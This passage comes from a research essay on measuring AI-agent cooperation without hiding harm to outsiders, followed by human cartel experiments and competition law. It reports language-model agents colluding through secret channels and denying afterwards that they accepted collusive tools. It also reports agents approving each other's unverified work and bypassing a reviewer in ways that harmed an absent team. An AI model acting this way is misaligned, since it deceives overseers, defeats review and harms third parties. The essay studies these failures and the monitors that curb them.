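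When one of these four models had accepted the collusive tool, the researchers asked it whether it had done so. The model denied it in 72 of 456 cases, and in 65 of those it had kept the tool. Almost all the denials came when the prompt said the observer could see only the agent's public report. Claude Sonnet 5 made about two thirds of the denials, but it also often denied accepting fair tools. A tester therefore needs the system's own records to find out which agents have joined an alliance.

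The offer benefits both partners and needs the consent of both, so a cooperation measure would normally count accepting it as cooperating. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of hints, but it chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time, and only 3% of its offers led to an alliance. A measure based on completed agreements would count this as a failure to cooperate, although Claude's refusal protected the two players whom the alliance would have excluded.

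### Losses without gains and gains without losses

The researchers measured the tools' effect on the players by running both games with four small open-weight models, three times per condition. They compared average scores before and after the tool became active, and made the same comparison in runs with no tool.

| Game and tool | Pair with the tool | Other two players |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup, private channel | 6.79 → 5.87 | 5.54 → 0.32 |
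| Cleanup, hints | 6.35 → 6.61 | 6.19 → 0.06 |
| Liar's Bar, private channel | 10.33 → 31.80 | 2.99 → 3.06 |
| Liar's Bar, hints | 11.88 → 21.89 | 2.36 → 3.08 |

In Cleanup with a private channel, the colluders' average score fell, but not significantly (p = 0.062). The other two players lost 94% of their score, whereas they gained slightly in the runs without a tool. A tester who recorded only the colluders' payoffs would conclude that the channel had made no difference. The collusion is visible in the victims' scores and in the total for all four players, which fell by half.

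Counting cooperative moves would be misleading here. The colluders spent 64.6% of their actions on zapping both before and after they got the channel, and their cleaning went from 3.1% to 3.9%. The victims' cleaning fell from 31.2% of their actions to 0.6%. If cleaning is the cooperative move, the colluders' scores would stay nearly the same while the victims' scores dropped, so the victims would appear to be at fault. The paper suggests that colluders who agree not to zap each other can aim at the same victim, and a frozen agent can neither clean nor pick apples. The victims had previously done about ten times as much cleaning as the colluders. Losing that work probably explains why the colluders did not benefit from having the orchard almost to themselves.

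In Liar's Bar, by contrast, the colluders' average tripled with a private channel, mainly because they challenged each other less often. Their challenge rate fell from 97.6% to 30.7%, and 73.7% of their private messages contained a promise not to challenge. The other two players' average hardly changed.

The paper still counts this as weak collusion, in which every colluder gains and every victim loses. It measures the loss by comparing the victims' average of 3.06 with the 3.89 that the same players averaged in the runs without a tool. But the victims were already averaging 2.99 before the channel opened, so the channel does not explain that gap. In Cleanup, the gain is doubtful. The paper infers it from cumulative scores, but the colluders averaged 5.87 after activation, slightly below the 5.96 that the same pair averaged at that stage without a tool. On these averages, the case with the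 most obvious victims would not meet the formal definition, which is a reason to record outsiders' losses separately from insiders' gains.

The paper also reports equality, which is 1 when all players have the same score and falls as the scores spread apart. If two players score a each and the other two score b each,

equality = 1 − |a − b| / [2(a + b)].

Using the averages after the channel opened, Equality is 0.55 for Cleanup and 0.59 for Liar's Bar. The two games look almost equally unfair, although the outsiders lost nearly everything in one and almost nothing in the other. Equality shows that the players' outcomes have diverged, but not whether the winners took anything from the losers.

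These are small, old models, and the significance tests wrongly treat games in the same run as independent. That makes the p-value of 0.062 uncertain. It hardly weakens the finding that the victims in Cleanup collapsed, which happened with both tools but not without them.

### Messages and actions

The teams in *Colosseum* schedule hospital patients, allocate software tickets or arrange meetings. *Colosseum* uses a language-model judge to rate the agents' messages from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion. It also uses a measure called coalition advantage, which depends only on the agents' actions.

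Coalition advantage starts from each agent's regret, which is the reward it could have had by changing only its own action, minus the reward it got:

coalition advantage = average regret outside the coalition − average regret inside it.

Suppose two coalition members take the tickets that suit them best and mislead two colleagues into taking tickets worth 6 when tickets worth 10 were available. The members' regret is 0, their colleagues' is 4, and the coalition advantage is 4.

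The measure can miss harm from exclusion. Suppose the coalition privately agrees to claim every ticket worth 10, leaving its colleagues only tickets worth 3. If claiming a ticket someone else holds earns less than 3, the colleagues can do no better than 3. Their regret and the coalition advantage are then both 0, although the colleagues would have earned more under a fair division. Regret measures the opportunities an agent missed given what the others did, so it detects misdirection better than exclusion.

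Two agents with a private channel will naturally discuss who does what, and a judge may mistake this for collusion. The researchers therefore ran each team twice, once with only a public channel and once with an additional private channel between two agents chosen at random. Both runs used the same prompts, which did not hint at collusion. The researchers repeated this for 19 models, with ten pairs of runs each, and attributed any difference to the private channel.

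The judge's score rose by an average of 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). Coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but its interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so it may not have risen at all. It was above zero for 11 of the 19 models, about as many as expected by chance. When the researchers told the pair to maximise their joint reward, it was above zero for 15. The researchers use the term "collusion on paper" for cases where agents plan to collude in text but often choose harmless actions.

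GPT-4.1-mini may be an exception. The researchers ran it 50 times, and this time the increase was statistically significant. They treat the result as exploratory because they picked the model for its high coalition advantage in the main experiment.

Across models, the correlation between the two measures was −0.24 without instructions to collude and −0.14 with them, and neither figure differs reliably from zero. Writing style may partly explain the weak correlation. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote short, direct messages, and its judge score did not change when it got a private channel. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote longer messages, offered more coordination and scored higher. In another test, simply telling agents to maximise the coalition's reward raised coalition advantage more than telling them to deceive and manipulate colleagues, although the instructions to deceive presumably produce more incriminating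 messages.

Replacing the judge with people would probably not remove the disagreement. Three annotators rated 36 transcripts, and the judge agreed with their consensus about as well as one annotator agreed with the other two. The judge and the annotators read the same messages, which were poor evidence of the outcome.

The messages are still useful for preventing collusion. When a monitor read the private channel and posted any secret coordination publicly, the advantage of coalitions told to collude fell from 3.80 to 0.42.

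The researchers acknowledge that the comparison with a control group is limited because a private channel gives two agents both secrecy and more room to communicate. Some of the rise in either measure could come from the extra communication. A second channel that everybody can read would help separate the two effects.

Even the whole team's total may not reveal a coalition. In the hospital, one agent controls the shared supplies. When it joined a coalition that pursued its members' own rewards, the team's overall regret stayed between 0.04 and 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as for honest teams. The coalition still usually did better than its colleagues. As in the warehouse example, other gains can offset the victims' losses in the total.

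### Approving unchecked work

Reviewers can also cooperate at other people's expense by approving each other's work without checking it. Each gets its work approved, and whoever relies on the review bears the risk. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) reports that *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi and others, 2026) showed that agents can come to break a protocol through repeated interaction, even though nobody tells them to misbehave.

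*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) examines what happens to collusion once it exists. Two agents verified each other's work under a rule they could not satisfy, while a reward favoured acceptance. Cahyono then ended the reward and told the agents so. Pairs still accepted each other's unverified work in 56%, 100% and 97% of episodes in the three sets of results. A penalty had no significant effect.

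After the reward ends, the agents lose their original reason to approve each other's work. As in Cleanup, a tester who looks for a benefit to the agents may find none, even though the people who depend on the review are no safer than before.

Cahyono also replaced one member of a colluding pair. Without the reward, the remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts, while the newcomer never did. A measure that counts approval as cooperation would therefore give the colluder a score of up to 99% and the newcomer, which followed the rule, 0%. When the reward was still in place, the newcomer also started colluding, even if it ran on a different model.

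The Q-learning pricing agents, by contrast, lost most of their profit gain as soon as they were paired with unfamiliar partners. Pairing language-model agents with new partners would break up a colluding pair, but might put a colluder in each new pair. The collusion seems to depend on the agents' memory, since erasing it ended the collusion in every case, while agents that kept part of it often continued to collude.

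Approving unchecked work breaks the rule, but it harms someone only if the work is faulty. Cahyono tested whether agents that had colluded would also approve faulty work, by repairing the channel that had caused the collusion and then planting faults. The agents rejected the faulty work as reliably as fresh agents did, immediately and without a monitor. They had adapted to a rule that nobody could follow, rather than becoming indifferent to bad work. An approval rate alone would therefore exaggerate the danger they pose once the rule works again. Until then, though, the people who rely on the work have no effective check on it.

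### Helping a colleague past the reviewer

Agents can also harm outsiders by helping each other. Choudhury and colleagues built FavorBench, a set of small software projects in which two agents, Alice and Bob, have separate tasks and no shared reward. Each may edit only the files it owns. If Alice needs a change to one of Bob's files, she must ask a reviewer, who approves only changes that do not harm an absent team. After two warm-up tasks, the reviewer becomes unavailable. Bob still has permission to edit the file, so he can make the change as a favour to Alice. The agents do not know what would harm the absent team.

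Some tasks contain a trap, in which the obvious change breaks the absent team's service, although a safe alternative always exists. To decide whether a favour caused the harm, the researchers undid only that change and checked whether the team's tests passed again. Across all four models, 43.7% of the favours on trap tasks did harm. The table shows results for runs with no traps in the warm-up tasks.

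| Model | Tasks with a favour | Tasks the requester passed | Harmful share of favours on trap tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 70.2% | 70.0% | 49.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.4% | 60.2% | 70.3% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 43.2% | 43.2% | 75.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29.0% | 29.0% | 0% |

Claude would rank last for cooperation by either the number of favours or the requester's pass rate. Yet it was the only model whose favours did no harm in these runs, because it often found the safer change. With traps among the warm-up tasks, its harm rate was still only 1.4%. FavorBench may understate how readily the models help in more realistic conditions. When the researchers adapted a benchmark built from real open-source projects, at least one favour occurred in 95% of the runs for every model, and Claude did favours on 89% of tasks. They did not report whether these favours harmed absent teams,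 so it is unclear whether Claude would avoid harm there too.

Whether this is collusion depends on the definition. Bob earns nothing for helping, and he can't expect a favour in return because he never needs Alice's files. It is therefore not collusion under the payoff definition, which requires every colluder to gain. But the reviewer was there to protect the absent team, and the two agents cooperated and bypassed the reviewer, to that team's disadvantage. Someone reading a cooperation score would make the same error as with a cartel, even though neither agent meant any harm.

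The researchers tried several ways of preventing the collusion, all with GPT-6-Luna. Telling agents to send requests only to the reviewer ended direct requests, but Bob still saw the messages in the shared channel and volunteered. Favours fell from 86% of tasks to 61%, and they were as likely to do harm as before. Telling agents to edit only what their own task required ended the favours. Bob still passed all his tasks, but Alice passed none of hers. Judged by Alice's and Bob's payoffs, this rule made cooperation fail, but the absent team would consider it the first rule that worked.

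Two other measures reduced harm while keeping most of the help. On a set of trap tasks, GPT-6-Luna did favours 77.5% of the time, and 43.9% of those favours were harmful, so the absent team suffered harm on about 34% of tasks. A penalty for harmful favours lowered this to about 17%, partly because agents helped less often. Feedback that identified which earlier edits had broken the absent team's service lowered harm to about 18% of tasks, while favours rose to 87%. This feedback imposed no penalty, so the agents did less damage because they could see how their help had harmed the absent team.

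## Whether cooperators hold back when an outsider is harmed: experiments with people

Someone who cooperates with a partner may not care whether their cooperation harms anyone else. To test this, economists and psychologists give people two versions of the same game. The players can earn the same amounts in both, but in one, an outsider is worse off when they cooperate. If players who know this cooperate less, they are holding back for the outsider's sake.

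The two versions of the road repair example were paired the same way. The players' own payoffs don't change, so any difference in behaviour beyond chance must come from what happens to the outsider.

Detecting restraint requires comparing two versions of an experiment, one where cooperation can harm an outsider and one where it can't. In one of the experiments below, Norwegian students cooperated in only 37% of their decisions even when this affected nobody else. In another, 38% of German students cooperated when it could cost a bystander money, which is a sign of restraint only because 52% cooperated in the harmless version.

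### Cooperation at a student organisation's expense

In *Conspiracy Against the Public*, Johnsen and Kvaløy (2018) had 120 students at the University of Stavanger play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. After each round there was a 3/4 chance of another round with the same partner, so a match lasted about four rounds on average before everyone got a new partner. The analysis covers the first 31 matches, or about 126 decisions per student.

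Half the students played the ordinary game. For the other half, each defection also sent 25 points to StOr, a student welfare organisation at the university. Ten points were worth one Norwegian krone, and the instructions called the moves A and B.

| Moves | Players' payoffs | StOr's payoff in the harmful version |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 40, 40 | 0 |
| One cooperates, one defects | 12, 50 | 25 |
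| Both defect | 25, 25 | 50 |

Mutual cooperation gives the two players 30 more points than mutual defection and gives StOr 50 fewer. The students rated the importance of StOr's work at 6.8 out of 10 on average, so they were not indifferent to it.

Selfish players have the same reasons to cooperate in both versions. By the formula for the two sellers, the threat of permanent defection can keep them cooperating if the chance of another round is at least (50 − 40) / (50 − 25) = 0.4. Players who care about StOr are harder to keep together. If both value a krone for StOr at w kroner of their own, the required chance becomes

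(10 + 25w) / (25 − 25w),

which reaches 3/4 when w is 0.2. Even a modest concern for StOr should therefore be enough to make this kind of cooperation break down.

At first the students did hold back, but with experience they stopped.

| Share of decisions to cooperate | Without harm | With harm |
|---|---|---|
| First match, first round | 55% | 35% |
| First match, all rounds | 44% | 23% |
| All matches, first rounds | 49% | 57% |
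| All matches, all rounds | 37% | 48% |

The differences in the first match are statistically significant. Over all matches and rounds, the 11-point difference in the other direction is significant only at the ten per cent level, and the difference in first rounds is not significant. After adjusting for the students' characteristics and for the match and round, Johnsen and Kvaløy estimate the overall difference at 14 points, significant at the one per cent level. It was 2 points in the first ten matches, 16 in the next ten and 21 in the last eleven. Pairs in the harmful version also kept cooperating for longer.

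These students would look like better cooperators than those in the harmless version if we only counted cooperative moves. If they had cooperated only as often as the others, StOr would have received 15.75 points per decision instead of 13.

### Bonds between partners

Johnsen and Kvaløy take their explanation from the economists Malmendier and Schmidt. In this theory, players care more about a partner who treats them better than they expected. When cooperation harms StOr, players expect their partners to defect. If a partner cooperates anyway, the player puts more weight on that partner's payoff and cooperates in return. Johnsen and Kvaløy see something similar in real cartels. They quote a member of a cartel in lysine, an animal feed additive, who was caught on tape saying, "Our competitors are our friends. Our customers are the enemy."

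This account fits the early restraint better than the later matches. Students changed partners every few rounds, and in the last ten matches of the harmful version more than 60% of them began by cooperating. A cooperative partner can hardly have been surprising by then, yet the difference between the versions was at its largest. Perhaps the students had learned from one another that few people would defect for StOr's sake. That would explain why the restraint disappeared, but not why they cooperated more than students in the harmless game.

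A final task could have helped to settle this. After the last match, each student chose alone between getting 40 points and getting 25 points with another 25 going to StOr. Students who had cooperated at StOr's expense but then gave to it when alone would probably have been loyal to their partners rather than indifferent to StOr. The paper does not report what the students chose. Research on cheating gives some reason to expect people to act differently together than alone. *Trust and trustworthiness in the villain's dilemma* cites three studies in which people cheated more when they could do it together than when they were alone, although the partners' interests did not conflict in those studies.

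The statistical evidence is also weaker than would be expected from the number of students. Each version had only three sessions of 20 students, who kept meeting others in the same session. If the students in one session happened to develop a habit of cooperating, cooperation would be higher among a third of the students in that version. The standard errors account for repeated decisions by the same student but not for students influencing one another within a session.

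The claim that harm to the public increases collusion has become more cautious over time. Johnsen (2017) reported more collusion when it was at the public's expense, and the 2018 paper states that the harm "increases collusive behavior". *Conspiracy against the public* (Johnsen and Kvaløy, 2021), the journal version, says only that the harm "tends to increase" it, and that experienced players cooperate at least as much as in the harmless game. The weaker claim is easier to defend and is enough to show that good cooperators may not spare outsiders.

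### Experiments in which players held back

Two earlier studies by the same pair of economists had conflicting results. Engel and Zhurakhovska (2011), in *Oligopoly as a Socially Embedded Dilemma. An Experiment*, used a game with neutral labels in which cooperation could harm a third participant. They expected the harm to reduce cooperation, but it had no effect. When they controlled for what players believed their partners would do, the harm increased cooperation.

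That second result needs careful interpretation because it controls for beliefs. If the harm makes players expect less cooperation and they cooperate less in response, the control removes this effect and leaves only how players behave at a given level of trust. Because the harm may have changed those beliefs, people who still expect a partner to cooperate at a bystander's expense may also differ from those who expect cooperation in a harmless game. The comparison without controls is more useful here because the bystander's losses depend on what players actually do.

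In the later study, *Conditional cooperation with negative externalities*, Engel and Zhurakhovska (2014) found that harm to an outsider significantly reduced conditional cooperation, which is cooperation that depends on expecting others to cooperate too. They ruled out dislike of inequality, reciprocity and concern for the total payoff as explanations, and concluded that only an aversion to guilt could account for the results. Guilt was strongest when the players profited from harming the outsider, as members of a cartel do. Their discussion paper of the same title (Engel and Zhurakhovska, 2012) appears to be an earlier version of this study, so it should not count as separate evidence.

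The 2011 analysis with controls and the 2014 study conflict, since both concern how willing people are to cooperate given what they expect of a partner. A more recent experiment, *Gender and Cooperation in the Presence of Negative Externalities* (Haucap, Heldman and Rau, 2022), supports the 2014 study. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and ran the experiment online with students in Düsseldorf. Two players each chose a "high price" or a "low price" in a single round, and a third person made no decision. Including their starting money, the two players got 14 euros each if both chose the high price and 10 each if both chose the low one. If only one chose the low price, that player got 16 and the other got 8. In the harmless version, the third person always kept 6 euros. In the harmful version, the third person was left with 3 if both players chose the high price.

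Cooperation fell from 52% to 38% (p = 0.030) when mutual cooperation harmed a third person. The third person loses only when both players cooperate, which happens 27% of the time at the higher rate and 14% at the lower one if pairs form at random. The expected loss therefore falls by about half, proportionally more than cooperation does. Players held back even though mutual cooperation still raised the three people's combined total from 26 euros to 31.

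The players played a second game with a new partner, after learning that partner's age, gender and number of semesters studied. They again cooperated less in the harmful version, 30% against 47%.

The players' choices varied much more with what they expected of their partners than with the harm to the outsider. In the first game, the harm lowered the probability of cooperating by about 14 percentage points, while expecting the partner to cooperate raised it by about 47. Some of that 47-point difference may come from people assuming that others think as they do.

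Most of the restraint came from women, whose cooperation fell from 52% to 32%, while men's fell from 51% to 46%. In the harmful version, only 22% of the women who were more prone to guilt and shame cooperated, compared with 52% of the other women. But the gender difference in responses is only weakly significant, and Johnsen found the reverse in an earlier version of the Stavanger experiment. Psykologtidsskriftet's *Kvinner er verst til a konspirere* (2015) reports that women were the main drivers of collusion at the third party's expense in her doctoral thesis. She suggested that women may prefer a few close relationships and therefore put their partner first. Because the two studies found opposite results, gender is a poor predictor of who will hold back.

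### Why the results differ

Repetition may explain the difference, since the Düsseldorf players met each partner once, while the Stavanger students had time to build trust with a partner and learn what most people did. But repetition does not always remove restraint. In *Social Preferences and Collusion* (Cotten, Li and Santore, 2021), pairs of sellers repeatedly chose how much to produce. The consumer was either a robot or a person who earned nothing when the sellers successfully colluded. Sellers colluded less often and earned lower profits when the consumer was a person.

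The type of outsider may matter more. Cotten and colleagues' sellers could leave a particular person with nothing, and the players in Düsseldorf could take half of someone's money. In Stavanger, the outsider was an organisation that failed to receive a donation, and many people consider withholding a gift less serious than taking something away. The harmless version in Stavanger also did not mention StOr, so the two versions differ both in whether StOr appears and in whether it can lose. Giving StOr a fixed amount in the harmless version would have removed the first difference.

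How much people lose by holding back probably matters too. Johnsen and Kvaløy describe an experiment by Bland and Nikiforakis in which players paid to avoid imposing large losses on third parties, but ignored the third parties when their own interests conflicted strongly enough. They also cite work by Barr and Serra in which people offered fewer bribes when the harm to the public was high and the instructions described the situation as corruption.

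### Whether kindness to a partner extends to a third party

van der Iest, Dijkstra and Stokman (2011), in *Not ‘Just the two of us’*, used four prisoner's dilemmas that were identical for the two players. Each player got 3 dollars if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 5 and the other got nothing. Only the third party's payoff varied. The first study paid 176 American students, each of whom played one of the games. In the second, Dutch students played all four for imaginary points, and the analysis covers the 73 who answered every question about the rules correctly.

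| Third party | Its payoff if both cooperate | If one defects | If both defect | Cooperation, first study | Cooperation, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 30.2% | 35.6% |
| Unaffected | 2 | 2 | 2 | 38.6% | 36.1% |
| Loses from cooperation | 0 | 2 | 5 | 18.2% | 26.7% |
| Gains from cooperation | 5 | 2 | 0 | 28.9% | 33.3% |

Van der Iest and colleagues conclude that effects on a third party do not change cooperation overall, because none of the other games differed significantly from the one without a third party. But that comparison both adds a person and gives that person something to lose. The games in the second and third rows differ only in the third party's stakes. Between those two games, cooperation in the first study fell by about half, a significant difference (p = 0.028). This is one of several comparisons, so it is not strong evidence, but it is the comparison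 that the paired design requires.

The Dutch students also made nine choices about dividing points between themselves and one other person. In the first, the prosocial option gave each person 480 points, the individualistic option gave the student 540 and the other person 280, and the competitive option gave the student 480 and the other person 80. The number of prosocial choices therefore measures kindness to a single partner.

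Students who made more prosocial choices cooperated more when a third party gained from it. Van der Iest and colleagues report that these students did not defect more when a third party lost from cooperation, but the comparison is again with the game without a third party. Compared with the game in which the third party was unaffected, they held back from cooperating significantly more than other students.

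In that comparison, each additional prosocial choice multiplied the odds of cooperating by about 1.7 when the third party was unaffected, but by about 0.9, which is practically no relationship, when the third party stood to lose. When an outsider can lose, kind people have a reason to cooperate, for the partner's sake, and a reason to defect, for the outsider's. A test in which nobody else can lose does not show which reason they will act on.

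Competitive students defected more when this helped the third party, but probably not out of concern for it. Van der Iest and colleagues suggest that the third party's gain can serve as an excuse to do what is profitable anyway. The estimate is very uncertain because competitive choices were rare, fewer than one in nine on average. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a player who holds back has good motives, since someone who defects for profit protects the outsider only while defecting is profitable.

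Three of the experiments report cooperation rates for people new to the game. The second column below shows the outsider's loss from mutual cooperation divided by the players' joint gain.

| Experiment | Outsider loss per unit of insider gain | Cooperation without harm | Cooperation with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haucap and colleagues, first game | 0.38 | 52% | 38% |
| van der Iest and colleagues, first study | 1.25 | 39% | 18% |
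| Johnsen and Kvaløy, first round of first match | 1.67 | 55% | 35% |
| Johnsen and Kvaløy, all matches | 1.67 | 37% | 48% |

In all three experiments, first-time players cooperated 14 to 20 percentage points less when this harmed an outsider. Only Johnsen and Kvaløy followed players through dozens of matches, and their players' restraint did not last. A test that records only first moves could therefore make players look more considerate than they would be after practice.

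### Games that offer a harmless way to help

In these dilemmas, players cannot help their partner without harming the outsider. The same is true of a game by Jacobson and a co-author (2013), in which group members can pay into a common fund that benefits the group but hurts people outside it, as a dam might hurt those who live downstream. A player who contributes may want to help the group, may not care about the outsiders, or may even want to hurt them.

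The psychologists Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv separated these motives in a 2008 experiment with two rival groups. Each player could keep their money or put it into either of two pools. Both pools helped the player's own group equally, but one also took money from the other group. Someone who wants only to help their own group has no reason to choose the harmful pool. Players mostly chose the harmless one, which suggests that loyalty to a group does not usually include a wish to hurt outsiders.

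This is reassuring about motives but less so about cartels, because two sellers who want a higher joint profit often have no harmless pool to pay into. Their extra money comes from the buyers. The Stavanger students left StOr with less, and they didn't need any ill will towards it to do so. Offering a harmless alternative tests whether players will avoid harm when they give up nothing by doing so, while the paired design tests whether they will sacrifice a gain.

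### The same design with software agents

An agent that learns only from its own profit cannot show restraint in a paired test. The Q-learning sellers would receive the same rewards in both versions, so any difference in their behaviour would be due to chance. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compares how often reinforcement-learning algorithms and people cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Even if an algorithm and a person cooperate equally often, the person may act differently on learning that an outsider is harmed. The algorithm can't respond to that harm unless its reward or its information includes the outsider.

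Language models can read about an outsider, so experiments can test how they respond. None of the language-model experiments discussed so far uses the full paired design. The offer of secret tools came closest, because some models that accepted a neutrally described channel mostly refused it when the researchers called it unfair to the other players. But only the description changed, so the models may have been reacting to the word "unfair" rather than to anyone's loss. In FavorBench, the harm varied between tasks, but the agents did not know what would cause the harm.

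A direct replication could give a language model the Stavanger payoffs. In one version StOr would receive 25 points for each defection, and in the other a fixed 50 points whatever the players did, so both prompts would mention StOr. Neutral names for the moves would be safer than "high price" and "low price", which a model might associate with competition law. The test should also run for dozens of matches, with a record of earlier ones in the prompt, because the students' restraint in the first match did not predict how they behaved later.

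## Which harms to outsiders should count against cooperation

In the experiments with people, the researchers chose the outsider and decided what it could lose. Outside the laboratory, almost any successful cooperation leaves somebody worse off. Two firms that jointly develop a better product take customers from a third, and a seller acting alone can do the same by cutting its price. In the sellers' market, a seller who cuts its price from 9 to 7 takes all of its rival's profit, but the buyers gain 220, and markets are supposed to work this way. A rule that counted every outsider's loss would penalize both the joint product and the price cut.

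### Four cases and four rules

A usable rule should give sensible results for a cartel, a joint product, a trade union and an agreement to pollute less. The numbers for all four examples are invented.

The two sellers in the cartel raise their price from 7 to 9. In the joint product case, two firms pool their research, and they and their buyers gain while a rival loses customers.

The union faces the only employer in a town. Ten people there would work for 10 an hour and five more for 14, and each worker produces goods worth 20 an hour. The employer pays everyone the same wage. If it deals with workers one at a time, it pays 10, hires ten people and earns 100 an hour. If the union holds out for 14, the employer hires all fifteen but earns only 90, so it loses 10 while the first ten workers gain 40 between them.

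In the last case, the two sellers charge 7, and making each unit causes 1 in damage to people who live nearby. A filter would prevent the damage and add 0.50 to the cost of a unit, but a seller who fitted one alone would lose money. Both sellers agree to fit filters and charge 8.

| Case | Insiders | Outsiders who lose | Outsiders who gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartel | +140 | buyers, −220 | none | −80 |
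| Joint product | +100 | rival, −70 | buyers, +60 | +90 |
| Trade union | +40 | employer, −10 | none | +30 |
| Filters | +60 | buyers, −120 | neighbours, +120 | +60 |

Most people would object to the cartel and accept the rest, though they might wonder why a filter that costs 0.50 raises the price by 1.

If any loss to an outsider counts against cooperation, all four cases fail. This rule covers every victim, but an agent could satisfy it only by doing nothing that matters to anyone else.

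A second rule compares what outsiders get with what they would have got if the insiders had acted independently. This clears the seller who cut its price independently and gives the cartel's harm a definite size. But the rival's loss of 70 still counts, because neither firm would have developed the joint product alone, and so do the employer's loss of 10 and the buyers' loss of 120. An exception for losses that come from a better or cheaper offer would clear the joint product, but not the union or the filters. Independent action can also be a poor standard. On GovSim's shared lake, fishers who act independently exhaust the stock, and an agreement to fish less would harm anyone who wanted cheap fish this year.

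The total in the last column is negative only for the cartel, so a rule that counts only a fall in total surplus agrees with common judgement in all four cases. This is partly luck, since the rule would miss the cartel with the shared warehouse, which raised the total. The total also doesn't show how the parties divide the gains. With filters, a price of 7.50 would have kept the sellers' profit at 360. The buyers would have lost 60 instead of 120, and the total would still have risen by 60. A union that held out for 18 would cost the employer 70 instead of 10 without changing the total. Applying the rule also requires a price for the pollution, because if the damage is less than 0.50 a unit, the filters cost more than they save.

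The remaining rule counts a loss if the insiders caused it by violating a right or the rules of the setting. Buyers in a market can expect sellers to set prices independently, but a rival seller has no right to keep its customers. In Liar's Bar, the card game with the secret channel, players expect bluffing, so a loss to a bluff doesn't count but a loss to a secret alliance does. Many countries exempt collective bargaining from their competition laws, so the union would usually pass. However, the answers depend on how good the setting's rules are. The workers would fail where the law forbids unions, and a marketplace owner who profits from high prices could write rules that permit a cartel. Because this rule depends only on whether there was a breach, it also can't distinguish a trivial harm from a serious one.

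The second and fourth rules correct each other's faults. The setting determines which losses count, and a comparison with independent action gives their size. In the filter case, the neighbours' gain could justify an agreement on filters but not one on prices, so the right comparison is with sellers who agree on filters and then price independently. If those sellers would have charged 7.50, the first 60 of the buyers' loss is the cost of cleaner production, and only the other 60 counts as harm from collusion.

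### Harm to buyers and proof of an agreement

Competition law exists largely to protect buyers, but its main prohibition applies to agreements. In the United Kingdom, this is the Chapter I prohibition in the Competition Act 1998. It covers agreements between businesses and "concerted practices", a looser form of coordination. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026), published by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority in March, describes four ways in which pricing software could lead to collusion, based on work by the legal scholars Ezrachi and Stucke:

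- Rivals agree to collude and use software to carry out the agreement. In a 2016 case, two online poster sellers had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon Marketplace and used pricing software to keep to it. This is plainly illegal.
- Rivals pass sensitive information to one another through a shared algorithm or data hub. This can be illegal even if they never explicitly agree on prices.
- Each firm uses software that reacts predictably, for example by following price rises and punishing cuts. The prohibition applies only if the conduct amounts to an agreement or concerted practice.
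- Advanced AI systems with the goal of maximising profit learn to coordinate, although no person intended it.

The buyers can lose the same amount in all four cases, but an agreement gets harder to prove further down the list.

A recent American case, *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment*, concerns the second kind. Hotel guests accused six casino-hotels in Atlantic City of fixing room rates through shared pricing software. According to Mondaq's *Leaving Las Vegas*, the complaint alleges that each hotel supplied its current, non-public prices and occupancy figures and that the hotels accepted the recommended rates about 90% of the time. Rates rose together while occupancy fell, which would be unexpected if the hotels were competing to fill rooms. A district court dismissed the case in 2024, noting that the hotels had adopted the software at different times over 14 years and could still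 set their own prices.

On 29 July 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit reversed that decision. The judges found it plausible that each hotel knew its recommendations drew on its rivals' private data and was committed to a common plan to follow them. They also said that such tools could let competitors coordinate "without ever communicating with each other". The judges were deciding whether the case could go ahead, so they took the allegations as true and made no finding on how the software works.

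The Ninth Circuit, another appeals court, had reached the opposite result in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group*, a case about Las Vegas hotels that used software from the same vendor. Mondaq's *Third Circuit Permits Algorithmic Pricing Case Against Atlantic City Hotels To Proceed* attributes the difference to the handling of confidential data. The Las Vegas plaintiffs did not allege that the vendor combined the hotels' data to calculate its recommendations, and the Ninth Circuit held that using the same software was not enough to infer an agreement. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels* that the Supreme Court had already declined to review *Gibson*, so the apparent conflict remains.

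Neither decision is much help to buyers who face agents like Fish and colleagues' GPT-4 sellers, which had no vendor pooling their private data and could communicate only through their prices. PYMNTS's *The Antitrust Landscape for Algorithmic Pricing*, which summarises an analysis by the law firm Paul Weiss, reports that American courts have been less receptive to claims about software that uses public information or a company's own data. These buyers are still harmed, even though the evidence that courts usually look for doesn't exist.

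Courts have good reason to require evidence of an agreement before punishing anyone. If the cost of coffee beans doubles, every café in a street may raise its prices in the same week without having done wrong, and a fine for parallel price rises would punish them all. But someone who scores a cooperation test isn't imposing a fine and, unlike a court, can run the competitive baseline, so they can count the buyers' loss without proving an agreement.

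Similarly, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can open a market investigation and remedy the effects of coordination without proving that the businesses reached a common understanding. Such an investigation could deal with agents that raise prices without communicating, but only after buyers have paid the higher prices.

An agreement can also exist without causing any loss. Two firms might agree to charge 9 and then both cheat from the first day, so that buyers pay 7 throughout. The firms would still have violated a strict ban on price-fixing. A test that measured only buyers' losses would miss this agreement, although the firms may keep their next one. Evidence of the agreement is useful as a warning of future harm, even though the agreement has caused none so far.

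### Letting rivals agree for a good cause

The agreement on filters has real counterparts. In 1999, the European Commission allowed washing machine makers to agree to stop producing their least efficient models. *Can Collaboration Promote Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Gomez Martinez, Onderstal and Schinkel, 2025) explains that the Commission expected buyers to save on electricity and water, and the environment to benefit. The Commission's 2023 guidelines permit some sustainability agreements, but only if buyers share in the benefits. The sellers with filters might fail that condition if their buyers live far from the factory, even though the neighbours gain as much as the buyers lose. American antitrust law does not recognise wider public interests as a defence.

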